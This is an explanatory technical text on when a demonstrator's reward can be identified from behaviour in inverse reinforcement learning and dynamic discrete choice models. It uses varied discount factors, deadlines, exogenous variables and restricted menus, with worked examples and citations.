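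Let a0 be the commuting action and let w be any function in K, so that T_a w is the same function d for every action a. Then T_a d = T_a T_a0 w = T_a0 T_a w = T_a0 d. The expected next value of d is therefore the same for every action, so d is also in K. Repeating the argument shows that every function that passes the one-step test also passes the two-step test and all longer ones.

Moves on the chequered board that wraps around commute, since right then up leads to the same cell as up then right. If each side has an even number of cells, adding 1 to the reward on black cells and subtracting 1 on white cells does not change behaviour at any discount factor, because the demonstrator alternates between the two colours whatever it does.

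If the actions don't commute, a third discount factor may or may not help. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which it does. The chances of moving to state 3 from states 1, 2 and 3 are 30%, 20% and 50%, whichever action the demonstrator takes. The actions change only how the remaining probability is split between states 1 and 2. The function that marks state 3 is therefore in K, and two discount factors leave the reward undetermined. But states 1 and 2 have different chances of leading to state 3, so the current action affects the chance of being in state 3 two steps later. This is enough for a third discount factor to identify the reward up to a constant.

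However, switching actions changes the chance of being in state 3 two steps later by at most 4 percentage points. The third discount factor would complete the identification if the observer knew the policies exactly, but it might add little with real data.

### Payoffs from things the demonstrator can't control

Exogenous variables are parts of the state that the demonstrator's actions do not affect at any horizon, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable whose next value depends only on its present value, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the demonstrators differ in their transition probabilities, including those of the exogenous variable.

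Suppose the workshop owner enjoys dry days, and each one is worth an extra 5 to her whether she runs the machine or repairs it. Her choices don't affect how many dry days she sees, so on every day the bonus raises the long-run value of running and of repairing by the same amount. That amount depends on her discount factor, but the bonus never affects her choice. The observer can therefore add any amount to the payoffs on dry days and any other amount to those on wet days without changing her predicted choices. This leaves one free number for each value of the exogenous variable, and a constant shift accounts for only one of them.

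The same fact helps people who design rewards. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an algorithm that learns to manage a mobile phone network and loses a point for each customer with a slow connection. Much of its score depends on how many customers happen to be online, which makes it hard to tell whether an action helped. They prove that if the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the actions can affect, the value function splits the same way, and any policy that is optimal for the second part alone is optimal for the whole. The designer can therefore discard the exogenous part so that the algorithm learns faster. For the same reason, an observer can't recover the exogenous part from an optimal policy.

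The observer can still learn how an exogenous variable changes the comparison between actions. If rain makes repairs more expensive, the owner repairs less on wet days, and the observer can measure the size of this effect from a myopic owner's log-odds.

Behaviour can fail to reveal an unpredictable variable's direct payoffs, and also its effect on the payoffs of other variables. Suppose each day is equally likely to be dry or wet, independently of other days, and both payoffs of a good machine rise by 1 on dry days and fall by 1 on wet days. The owner's choice today determines the condition of her machine tomorrow, but she can't foresee tomorrow's weather, so the change adds nothing to what she expects from a good machine, and her behaviour doesn't reveal it under any discount factor. If dry days tended to follow dry days, she would have an extra reason to repair on a dry day, and her behaviour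 would reveal the change.

### Whether the gap affects predictions

An observer who wants only to predict behaviour in one new situation doesn't need to know the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues find that all rewards fitting two demonstrators' behaviour also give the right policy for a third exactly when watching the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. The third demonstrator may have a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

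They turn this into a comparison of ranks. Adding a third demonstrator adds |S| unknowns, one for the value it attaches to each state. If the new equations only determine those values, the rank of the system rises by exactly |S|. If the rank rises by more, the equations also constrain the reward, so some reward that fitted the first two demonstrators must give a wrong prediction for the third. In the three-state world, the rank rises from 4 with two discount factors to 8 with three. This increase of 4 is one more than the number of states, so the prediction can fail, and it does for the myopic demonstrator.

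Payoffs that depend only on an exogenous variable pass this test for any new discount factor. The observer can be completely wrong about how much the owner enjoys dry days and still correctly predict how an owner with a different discount factor would treat her machine.

Rolland and colleagues checked a case of this kind in a gridworld with wind. The state is one of 400 combinations of the demonstrator's cell and the current wind direction. The wind pushes the demonstrator one extra step, and its direction is drawn independently at each step from a fixed distribution. As the theory requires, two demonstrators with different discount factors did not identify the reward, but the recovered reward produced the right policy at a third discount factor. The moves do not quite commute because of the edges of the board, so commuting is sufficient for such predictions but not necessary. The predictions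 do require every function in K to keep passing the test at later steps.

When Rolland and colleagues varied the wind instead of the discount factor, they needed more demonstrators to predict behaviour under a new wind distribution. Demonstrators beyond the fourth added no information. They conjecture that the number needed is related to how many directions the wind can take.

The missing payoffs start to matter if the demonstrator gains some control over the variable or learns to predict it. An owner who could move her workshop to a drier town would need to weigh the cost of moving against her enjoyment of dry days, which cannot be inferred from her past behaviour. In the coin-toss example, the missing payoffs would also start to influence her repairs if she had a reliable weather forecast.

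Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that a recovered reward gives exactly the right policy for every transition law in some region only if it is correct up to a constant. Such a region includes small changes to the transition probabilities in every direction, and some of those changes would make the weather respond slightly to the owner's actions. So a reward with an unidentified exogenous part may be safe for predicting behaviour at another discount factor, but it is not safe for predicting the response to an arbitrary change in the environment.

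### Narrowing the reward to known features

Instead of gathering more data, the observer can assume more about the reward. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of given features of the state and action, but doesn't know the weights. A hidden change is then possible only if it is also a weighted sum of those features. In the three-state world, two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if the observer also knows that B and C have the same reward. The hidden change subtracts 1.4 at B and adds 0.45 at C, so adding any nonzero multiple of it would make the two rewards differ.

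Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this case too. They add the features to the system of equations, which then has 2|S| + d unknowns. If some combination of the features equals the same number everywhere, the reward is identified up to a constant when the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination does, the rank can reach the full 2|S| + d, and the reward is then identified exactly, because adding a constant would break the assumed form of the reward.

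They applied the test to a standard model of corporate investment. A firm has a stock of capital and faces an exogenous productivity shock that tends to persist from one period to the next. Each period the firm chooses how much to invest. With 20 levels of capital, 20 levels of the shock and 20 rates of investment, the model has 400 states and 8,000 unknown payoffs. Two versions of the firm faced shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The experiment varied the shocks and kept the discounting the same, although the theorem covers changes in both.

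Without restrictions on the reward, the rank was 552, below the required 799. This leaves 248 numbers in the reward undetermined, including the constant shift. Payoffs that depend only on the shock account for 20 of them, so other features of the model must account for the rest. Even so, the recovered reward correctly predicted the firm's behaviour when the volatility was 0.6.

Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the payoff was a weighted sum of sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. Sales and remaining capital therefore raise the firm's payoff, and investment lowers it.

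This success depends on the choice of features. The model assumes that the shock affects the firm's payoff only by raising or lowering sales, which rules out a payoff that is higher in good times whatever the firm does. If the analyst added the shock itself as a fourth feature, they couldn't identify its weight. The restriction is an assumption, much like an anchor action, and the firm's behaviour can't confirm it.

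Economists who study competing firms face a similar trade-off. In a dynamic game, a firm's payoff may depend on what its rivals do. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much variation an observer needs to identify that payoff when the discount factor is known. Without restrictions on the payoff, the observer needs at least two transition laws and a minimum number of different rival policies, and having more of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other. With 10 states and three rivals that can each be in or out of the market, their formula gives a minimum of nine rival policies. If the payoff is linear in the number of active rivals, the minimum falls to three, and a single transition law can be enough.

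Even when the features are known, the available data may not determine all of their weights. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose which of several environments to watch the demonstrator in. For each environment, they identify which combinations of weights don't affect the demonstrator's behaviour, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. Their method then picks the environment expected to add the most information. They prove that the loss from using the recovered reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. In other environments, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a bias that further demonstrations can't remove.

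## What do deadlines reveal?

A demonstrator's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches, because the future counts for less. Suppose the workshop owner is about to retire and will scrap her machine for nothing at the end of her last day. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, she repairs a worn machine 64% of the time on her second-to-last day but only 12% of the time on her last. Her tastes are the same on both days, so an observer can compare her choices across the two days instead of finding a second person with exactly the same tastes.

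Write v_n(s) for the value of state s with n steps left, and v_0(s) for the terminal payoff, which the demonstrator collects in whatever state it ends up in. The long-run value of an action with n steps left is then

Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v_{n−1}(s')

and v_n follows from Q_n by the same formula as before. Without a deadline, the same unknown v stood on both sides of the equation, which is why the observer could choose it freely. With a deadline, the values form a chain that ends in v_0. If the terminal payoff is 0 everywhere, the last choice is a myopic one, and its log-odds give the differences between the actions' immediate payoffs. Each earlier step adds one more layer of future payoffs.

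### The last three steps in a small world

In the three-state world of the previous section, suppose the demonstrator gets 0 for going from A to B and 1 for going from A to C. It gets 2 at B, which leads to A, and 0 at C, which leads to B. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the terminal payoff be 0.

With one step left at A, only the immediate payoffs count, so the log-odds of going to B are 0 − 1 = −1. With two steps left, going to B also brings 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the next step, while going to C brings nothing more, so the log-odds rise to 0.8. With three steps left, the demonstrator also counts the step after that. A with one step left is worth log(e⁰ + e¹), or about 1.31, so B with two steps left is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1.31, or about 3.18. C with two steps left is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The log-odds therefore fall to 0.9 × 3.18 − (1 + 0.9 × 1.8), or about 0.24.

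An observer who sees only the three log-odds can work backwards to the payoffs:

| Evidence | What it equals | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| −1 with one step left | r(A→B) − r(A→C) | Going to B pays 1 less than going to C |
| Rise of 1.8 with the second step | 0.9 × [r(B) − r(C)] | B pays 2 more than C |
| Fall of 0.56 with the third step | 0.81 × [v_1(A) − r(B)] | A with one step left is worth 0.69 less than B pays |

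The last row needs one more calculation. On its last step at A, the demonstrator goes to C 73% of the time, so v_1(A) is r(A→C) − log 0.73, or r(A→C) + 0.31. The reward for going to C is therefore 1 less than the reward at B. If the observer sets r(C) to 0, the other rewards are 2 at B, 1 for going to C and 0 for going to B, which are the true values.

Only the third log-odds relates the payoffs at A to those elsewhere. Adding 1 to both payoffs at A leaves the first two unchanged and raises the third by 0.81.

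### What each extra step adds

This world needed three steps here and three discount factors in the previous section, and the two numbers match for a reason. Suppose a change to the reward leaves behaviour the same at every distance from the deadline. With one step left, the change must add the same amount to every action in a state, so it is a function of the state alone. With two steps left, the demonstrator's choice must not affect the function's expected value one step ahead, so the function lies in K. With three steps left, the choice must not affect its expected value two steps ahead either.

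Each further step extends this condition by one step, as each further discount factor does, so N steps leave as many payoffs undetermined as N discount factors. No deadline reveals payoffs from the weather. If one action commutes with all the others, the last two steps reveal everything a longer deadline could. Two steps are enough in the workshop, where K contains only constants.

All this assumes that γ is above 0 and that the observer sees every state at every distance from the deadline. The second assumption is often false. If every episode in the three-state world starts at A and lasts three steps, the demonstrator is never at A with two steps left, because returning to A takes at least two moves.

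### How long must the deadline be?

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gave the first conditions for this setting. It distinguishes weak identifiability, where the observer knows the total payoff of every path from a given start up to a constant, from strong identifiability, where the observer knows the payoff of every action in every state up to a constant.

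They prove that noisy-optimal behaviour always gives the weaker kind of knowledge when transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state. In their version of the model, which does not discount the entropy bonus, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total payoff. An observer who counts how often the demonstrator takes each path can calculate the differences between the paths' total payoffs. If the paths are varied enough, the observer can then find the single payoffs by solving linear equations, one for each path.

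Kim and colleagues test for variety using a graph with one node for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can come next. They call the graph coverable if, from some starting pair, the demonstrator can be at any pair after exactly T0 steps, and they prove that a coverable graph gives strong identifiability when the horizon is at least 2T0. If the demonstrator can get from any pair to any other, coverability is also necessary, and it is equivalent to the graph being aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single place where the demonstrator can stay put is enough to make such a graph aperiodic, because it creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values in a maze of cheese, scents and traps should let the mouse stand still.

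Even weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. In the paper's counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the demonstrator does. One state has a reward 10 higher than every other state, yet the demonstrator behaves exactly as it would if all the rewards were equal.

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to any known terminal payoff. They first use the last step to express the whole reward in terms of v_1. For any fixed sequence of actions from the starting state, applying the reward formula at each step then expresses the starting value as a known number plus a weighted sum of the values v_1(s). The weight on v_1(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. Every sequence must give the same starting value, so each sequence provides one linear equation for v_1.

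Two conditions make this work:

- **Full access** means that every state has some chance of being the one where the demonstrator makes its last choice.
- **Full action rank** means that the action sequences produce |S| linearly independent lists of expected visits.

With both full access and full action rank, a reward that stays the same over time and fits the behaviour is unique up to a constant. With full access but not full action rank, the ambiguity remains. If transitions are random, the "actions" in these sequences have to include rules such as "run if the machine is good, repair if it is worn". Without such rules, two states that respond to the same action in opposite ways could cancel out in the expected visits, and the condition would fail in cases where the observer can recover the reward.

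Cao and colleagues also show how long a horizon is enough when transitions are deterministic. Let d be the largest number of moves needed to reach any state from the start. If the demonstrator can stay put at the start, d + 1 steps are enough. If two loops through the start have lengths R and R' with no common factor, d + RR' steps are enough. The same bounds hold for random transitions if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

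These bounds are sufficient but not tight. In the three-state world, A lies on loops of length 2 and 3, and every state is at most one move away, so Cao and colleagues' bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 steps. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires 11. But at γ = 0.9, four steps satisfy both of Cao and colleagues' conditions, although they provide only weak evidence. An episode of four steps from A shows the choice there with four, two and one steps left. Adding 1 to both payoffs at A changes the log-odds with four steps left by only 0.081, a tenth of the effect with three steps left, so a somewhat longer episode is worthwhile.

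Checking full action rank by listing sequences soon becomes impractical, since four actions over 15 steps allow more than a billion of them. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) instead write one linear equation for each action in each state that the demonstrator can reach at each step. The unknowns are the payoffs and the values v_n, and the test is whether the solutions for the payoffs differ only by a constant. The computation grows polynomially with the horizon. They applied the test to a five-by-five gridworld in which each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the demonstrator to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. With 15 steps, the observer could recover the reward from any starting cell. Cao and colleagues' shortcut for random transitions doesn't cover this case, because an interior cell has four actions and five possible next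 cells.

### Worlds that cycle

The test failed when Shehab and colleagues removed the option to stay in the same cell. Without that option, the demonstrator alternates between black and white cells whatever it does, as on the chequered board in the previous section.

The three-state world fails in the same way if C leads to A instead of B. The demonstrator is then at A on every second step. Suppose we add 100 to both payoffs at A. Every path from a given state to the deadline visits A at the same times, so every path gains the same amount and no choice changes, however long the deadline is.

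If the length of every loop is divisible by some integer k > 1, the states fall into k groups that the demonstrator visits in a fixed order. The current group is then an exogenous variable, meaning the demonstrator's actions don't affect it, so payoffs that depend only on the group can't be inferred from behaviour under any deadline or any set of discount factors.

Payoffs can also remain partly undetermined in states that the demonstrator cannot return to. Cao and colleagues note that if the demonstrator leaves its starting state at once and never comes back, adding a constant to the payoffs there does not change its choices. Shehab and colleagues blocked off a strip of the grid so that the demonstrator could leave it but not re-enter. When the demonstrator started inside the strip, the payoffs there remained partly undetermined. In another blocked grid, they assumed that the reward was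 a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. This assumption restored identification for every placement of the landmarks they tried.

### If the terminal payoff is unknown

If the retiring owner can sell her machine at a price the observer does not know, the deadline no longer helps the observer infer her reward. Applying potential shaping to the reward with any function v, and adding v to the terminal payoff, raises the long-run value of every action in state s by v(s) at every distance from the deadline. Behaviour therefore never changes, which leaves the observer with |S| free numbers, as with one demonstrator and no deadline.

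A wrong guess about the terminal payoff also does not worsen the fit. If a buyer pays 2.32 more for a good machine than for a worn one, the retiring owner behaves the same way every day up to the last, because 2.32 is what the difference is worth to an owner who never retires. An observer who assumes that she scraps the machine can still explain her behaviour perfectly by using log π(a|s) as the reward. But that reward wrongly predicts that an owner who always acts optimally would keep repairing if half of her repairs failed.

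Miscounting the steps has the same effect. If the demonstrator has one more step than the observer thinks, it acts as if its terminal payoff were v_1, and some constant reward will always account for the error.

Economists often face this problem because they rarely follow people to the end of their working lives, or firms until they close. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, study data that stop before the decision-maker's final period. They find that the number of undetermined payoffs is comparable to the number of states over which the unknown continuation value is defined. One of their remedies is to assume that payoffs stay the same over time. By the shaping argument, this assumption cannot be enough without another, such as an anchor action, if the transition probabilities are also constant.

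Another of their remedies, finite dependence, applies when later choices can erase the effects of the present one. In the workshop, a repair tomorrow leaves a good machine whatever the owner does today, so the observer can compare today's options without considering anything after tomorrow. If the observer assumes that a repair costs the same for a good machine as for a worn one, the difference in value between them is the log of the ratio of the owner's repair rate for worn machines to her rate for good ones. For the far-sighted owner with no deadline, this gives 2.32, the same figure that earlier required two owners with different discount factors. However, her behaviour cannot confirm the assumption that the repair costs are equal.

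In the published version of the paper, Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) show that an analyst with such data can still predict the response to a temporary change in payoffs, such as a subsidy that lasts a year. The subsidy adds the same known amount to the true reward and to every other reward that fits the data, so they all give the same forecast. Arcidiacono and Miller also find that predictions of the response to changed transition probabilities generally fail.

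Data that include the final period can make an anchor action unnecessary. In *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model*, Bajari, Chu and colleagues study problems with a terminating action, which ends the decision problem early. They give conditions under which an analyst can recover the payoffs of all actions without fixing any of them in advance.

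### If the demonstrator ignores the deadline

A demonstrator that ignores the deadline acts as if its terminal reward were the value of continuing forever. In the original three-state world, its log-odds of going to B would be about 0.20 at every step. State B gives 2 more reward than state C, and going to B gives 1 less than going to C. But an observer who believes the demonstrator is planning for the deadline would conclude that the two states give equal rewards and that going to B gives 0.20 more.

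Behaviour that stays the same right up to a deadline has two explanations. Either the demonstrator is not taking the deadline into account, or it values every state equally and has nothing to plan for. An observer cannot tell which is true from the choices alone, and would need other evidence that the demonstrator knows about the deadline and cares about what comes next.

### If the reward changes over time

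So far the reward has been the same at every step. If it can change from step to step, the observer gains nothing from the deadline, because each step adds its own set of unknown payoffs. Three steps in the three-state world involve 12 payoffs, but the observer still has only three log-odds. The same behaviour would come from a demonstrator that never plans and whose preference for going to B over C is −1 on the last step, 0.8 on the step before and 0.24 on the step before that. Likewise, the retiring owner may repair less on her last day because she has grown tired of repairs.

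A compromise is to let the reward change, but as seldom as possible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the explanation with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch of time for as long as a constant reward fits it, then starting a new one. By the shaping argument, if a constant reward fits a stretch with one value function at its end, another constant reward fits with any other value function there, so an earlier choice of values can't force an unnecessary change. The published proof adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be constant, but shaping it at every step fixes the proof.

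In a gridworld with 50 steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy. With a million recorded episodes it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. It needed eight million to find all five every time. It erred by finding too few changes, because a simpler explanation was enough to fit a smaller dataset. An observer with few episodes could therefore conclude that the demonstrator's reward was stable when it had changed several times.

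### A deadline is not a low discount factor

Both a deadline and a low discount factor make a demonstrator care less about the distant future, and analysts often use one to stand for the other. This substitution is exact when a task has a constant chance of ending after each step. If that chance is 10%, a demonstrator that doesn't otherwise discount its payoffs acts as if γ were 0.9. But its expected time remaining never changes, so it follows a single policy throughout. With a known deadline, the policy differs at each step, and those differences give information about the reward.

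In the three-state world, the original payoffs with γ = 0.9 lead to these choices:

| Steps left | Probability of going from A to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 53% |
| No deadline | 55% |

The probability goes up and down as the deadline moves further away. Without a deadline, it rises steadily with the discount factor, from 27% at γ = 0 to 45% at γ = 0.5 and 55% at γ = 0.9. It approaches 57% as γ nears 1, so no discount factor gives 69%.

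This is because a deadline removes all later rewards at once, while discounting reduces them gradually. With two steps left, the demonstrator counts the payoff of 2 at B at nine-tenths of its value and everything later at zero, so it ignores that going through C would bring it to B one step later. A discount factor high enough to make B attractive also gives weight to that later visit. An analyst who replaced the deadline with a low discount factor would have to change the payoffs to explain the 69%. A present-biased demonstrator, which gives extra weight only to the current step, would fit neither model.

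An observer comparing demonstrators with different discount factors needs only one long record of each, but the demonstrators must share a reward. A deadline lets the observer learn from a single demonstrator, but as Cao and colleagues point out, this requires many separate episodes, because each episode shows the last step only once.

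## What does taking options away reveal?

Taking actions away changes what the future offers, whereas discount factors and deadlines change how much the future counts in a choice. A safety rule might forbid running a worn machine, a shop might run out of a product, or a job-seeker might receive no offers. Suppose a noisy-optimal demonstrator has fewer actions available in some states and plans for this, and her remaining actions still lead where they did before. Her behaviour can then reveal her discount factor, but it cannot remove the ambiguity that shaping creates in her reward.

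### A single choice

In a one-off choice, the log-odds of option a against option b are (r(a) − r(b))/λ. This depends only on the payoffs of a and b, so adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds between them. This property is Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Someone who picks tea half the time, and coffee and juice a quarter of the time each, will pick tea two-thirds of the time when the juice runs out. An observer who had seen her choose from all three drinks could have calculated this in advance, so the smaller menu adds no information. Smaller menus can still replace the larger one, since her choices between tea and coffee and between coffee and juice imply her odds between tea and juice.

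### Smaller menus over time

In a sequence of choices, removing an option can change the odds between those that remain, because it changes what they lead to. Suppose an inspector forbids the workshop owner to run a worn machine, so she has to repair it. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, she now runs a good machine 93.1% of the time, down from 94.9%, because running it today forces her to repair it tomorrow.

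Removing actions reveals nothing new about the agent's reward. Shaping with a function φ raises the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, φ(s). This remains true when some actions are removed, so the odds among the remaining actions are the same under the shaped reward as under the true one. Every reward that fits the agent's behaviour with all actions available is the true reward plus some shaping, so all these rewards give the same prediction once some actions are removed.

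The observer can even make the prediction without choosing a realistic reward. With λ log π(a|s) as the reward, every state is worth 0 on the full menu. On the smaller menu, each state is worth −ℓ(s), where ℓ(s) is the loss that the restriction causes:

ℓ(s) = −λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(−γ T_a ℓ(s)/λ), summed over the actions left in s.

The equation has one solution when γ is below 1. The log-odds of a against b then fall by γ(T_a − T_b)ℓ/λ. In the workshop, the loss is 2.99 with a good machine and 3.34 with a worn one. Running the machine leads to the larger loss, so its log-odds fall by 0.9 times the difference, or about 0.32, which gives the 93.1%. The losses are also correct, because shaping raises the value of a state by the same amount with and without the rule. So the observer can work out how much the owner loses under the rule without knowing what she earns.

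Economists reached the same result while studying forecasts. They have used dynamic models to predict what would happen if a government abolished social security, if patients could not switch medicines, or if politicians leaving Congress could not take private jobs. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove that all payoffs consistent with the data give the same forecast when an option is removed, provided that the states, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the other payoffs stay the same. Forecasters therefore don't need to know which of these payoffs are correct, but removing an option can't help an observer choose between rewards, because they all predict the same outcome. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that the effects of changing the discount factor generally cannot be predicted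 from the original data, which is why such a change was informative earlier.

Removing an option sometimes removes states too. In a model of firms entering and leaving markets, for instance, the state may record what the firm did last period, so removing an action also removes the states that record it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the forecast still holds if the state consists only of the last action and an exogenous variable. In other cases it depends on where the demonstrator goes instead of the missing states, because redirecting the demonstrator changes the transition probabilities.

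When an option is added, the forecast generally fails because the new option's payoff is unknown, unless the option is a suitable combination of old ones. An example is letting a coin decide between running and repairing the machine, if the toss itself doesn't affect the payoff. Once the observer has seen how often the demonstrator takes a new option, its payoff can be inferred along with the others, but there is still one free number for each state. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say that choice data can determine only a narrow set of forecasts exactly, and derive bounds for others.

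### What the argument needs

Changing the menu of available actions cannot remove the ambiguity due to reward shaping, no matter which menus the observer sees or how many. This requires the demonstrators to share a discount factor and transition probabilities, and to choose according to differences in long-run value.

The stronger claim, that smaller menus add nothing at all, also requires that the observer has seen choices from the full menu in every state. Someone who had only watched the owner under the inspector's rule would know nothing about the payoff from running a worn machine, and would learn about it when the rule was lifted.

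The form of the noise also matters. Logit noise is enough, and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues allow any known distribution of shocks that gives every action some chance. If the noise is unknown, smaller menus can help to determine it. For example, if the odds between tea and coffee change when the juice runs out, the noise isn't logit. If there is no noise and the demonstrator always acts optimally, taking away the favourite option reveals the second favourite, so smaller menus are much more useful in that case.

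Finally, the observer has to know γ, because the equation for ℓ contains it. If the observer doesn't know γ, the prediction for the smaller menu is no longer unique, and the demonstrator's actual response becomes informative.

### Finding the discount factor

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between X and Y today. Both lead to the same state tomorrow, where she is equally likely to take either of two options. On some days, she learns before choosing that only one of tomorrow's options will be available if she picks Y. Nothing else differs between those days and the others.

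With λ = 1, two options that each have long-run value q are together worth log(2e^q), or q + ln 2, and one alone is worth q. Choosing Y leaves her one option tomorrow instead of two, which lowers the value of tomorrow's choice by ln 2, or about 0.693. Discounted to today, the loss is γ ln 2. If the log-odds of Y fall by 0.624 on days with a warning, γ is 0.624/0.693, or 0.9. If she is indifferent between X and Y without a warning, she picks Y 35% of the time with one, whereas a myopic demonstrator would still pick it half the time.

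The observer doesn't need to know the payoffs or the temperature λ for this. The loss is λ ln 2 for any λ, but it is divided by λ in the log-odds, so λ cancels.

Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, turns this idea into a general method. He looks for two states, A and B, and two actions, a and b, that satisfy an exclusion restriction with three parts:

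- Each action has the same immediate payoff in A as in B.
- Each action has the same transition probabilities in A as in B.
- Taking a is more likely to lead to a restricted menu at the next step in B than in A.

Let ρ(s,a) be the probability that taking a in state s leads to a restricted menu. Let L(a) be the expected loss if it does. In each possible next state, the loss is −log of the probability that the demonstrator, given the full menu, would have chosen something that is also on the restricted one. If she would have done so half the time, for example, the loss is ln 2. Write Δ(a) for ρ(B,a) − ρ(A,a), the extra risk of restriction in B. Subtracting the log-odds of a against b in state B from those in state A removes the payoffs and everything else that the two states share, which leaves

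difference in log-odds = γ [Δ(a)L(a) − Δ(b)L(b)]

Schneider's rank condition is that the bracket is not 0, so we can divide by it to get γ. If the extra risk affects only a, the condition holds whenever the restriction removes something the demonstrator might have chosen. If the risk affects both actions, the two losses can cancel, and the demonstrator then behaves the same in A and B however much she cares about the future.

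The formula can give a γ outside the range 0 to 1. A negative value would mean that the demonstrator prefers to lose options, so it is a sign that an assumption is wrong.

Schneider also gives a shorter formula for the case where the extra risk affects only a. It uses the change in the log-probability of a instead of the change in its log-odds, assuming that the probability of b stays the same. This assumption is wrong, because b becomes more likely when a becomes less attractive. In the example with X and Y, the shorter formula gives a discount factor of 0.52 instead of 0.9.

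### Replacing bus engines

Schneider illustrates the method with John Rust's well-known 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Each month, Zurcher could keep an engine, whose running costs rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it. Rust's data do not identify the discount factor γ without further assumptions. Schneider imagines that Zurcher keeps one spare engine and orders another whenever he uses it. If a strike delays the delivery, he cannot replace an engine two months in a row. The strike affects neither the mileage nor this month's costs, so comparing months with different risks of a strike would reveal γ.

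The rank condition barely holds in this example, because Zurcher would hardly ever want to replace an engine he had just replaced. If he would do so 1% of the time, losing the option lowers his expected value by −log 0.99, or about 0.01. A strike that was certain to happen would lower his log-odds of replacing the engine this month by 0.009 if γ is 0.9 and by 0.005 if γ is 0.5. Telling these two effects apart would take millions of recorded decisions.

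A warning that no engines will be available next month would work better. Suppose that if Zurcher keeps his engine now, he has a 10% chance of replacing it next month. Losing that option lowers his expected utility from next month onward by 0.105 if he keeps the engine now, but by only 0.01 if he replaces it now. The warning therefore raises his log-odds of replacing it now by 0.095γ, about ten times the previous effect.

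The two states must have the same transition probabilities, so they can differ in the risk of restriction at the next step but in nothing after that. If strikes tend to last, a strike this month also makes restrictions more likely in later months, and the simple comparison fails.

Schneider suggests other sources of variation, such as job offers for unemployed people, the approval of mergers and shortages of particular cars. With such data, the observer must also separate what people chose from what they could choose. Someone who does not start work may have turned down an offer or may not have had one. Schneider gives assumptions that let the observer infer from the data how often people were restricted, but if offers are not recorded, the estimate of γ depends on those assumptions.

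### Restrictions that last

Governments and firms often restrict one group and not another for years at a time. Schneider warns that comparing two such groups may not reveal γ, because their values differ in every later period, not just the next one. In problems with a deadline, the observer can instead estimate γ using the last period in which the groups differ and the one after it, for example when a programme helps some randomly chosen job-seekers find offers for a limited time.

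If there is no deadline and the observer has seen the full-menu behaviour in every state, the equation for ℓ gives the missing differences in value for each candidate γ. The observer can then look for the candidate that predicts the restricted behaviour. The workshop owner's full-menu behaviour implies that, under the inspector's rule, she will run a good machine 94.9% of the time if γ is 0, 93.7% if it is 0.5 and 93.1% if it is 0.9. The predicted percentage falls steadily as γ rises, so only one discount factor fits the restricted behaviour.

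In other problems, more than one value of γ can fit the same change in behaviour. Suppose a restriction cuts two equally likely options to one a step after action a, and four equally likely options to one two steps after action b. The first loss lowers the log-odds of a against b by γ ln 2, and the second raises them by γ² ln 4. A net fall of 0.055 fits both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4. Schneider's one-step comparison avoids this ambiguity because γ appears in it only once.

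### How much an extra option is worth

The loss of γ ln 2 depends on the logit model's assumption that two equally good options are worth more than one, which we cannot test using one-off choices. In the economists' version of the model, the second option adds value because the demonstrator will see tomorrow's shocks before she chooses and can take whichever option turns out better. In the machine-learning version, she earns an entropy bonus by dividing her choices between the two, and loses it when one is removed.

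Two demonstrators could choose in the same way today but value tomorrow's options differently. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator expects to choose perfectly in future, so she sees no gain in having two equally good options rather than one. The warning about Y would not change her behaviour, and an observer who assumed the standard model would conclude that she was myopic.

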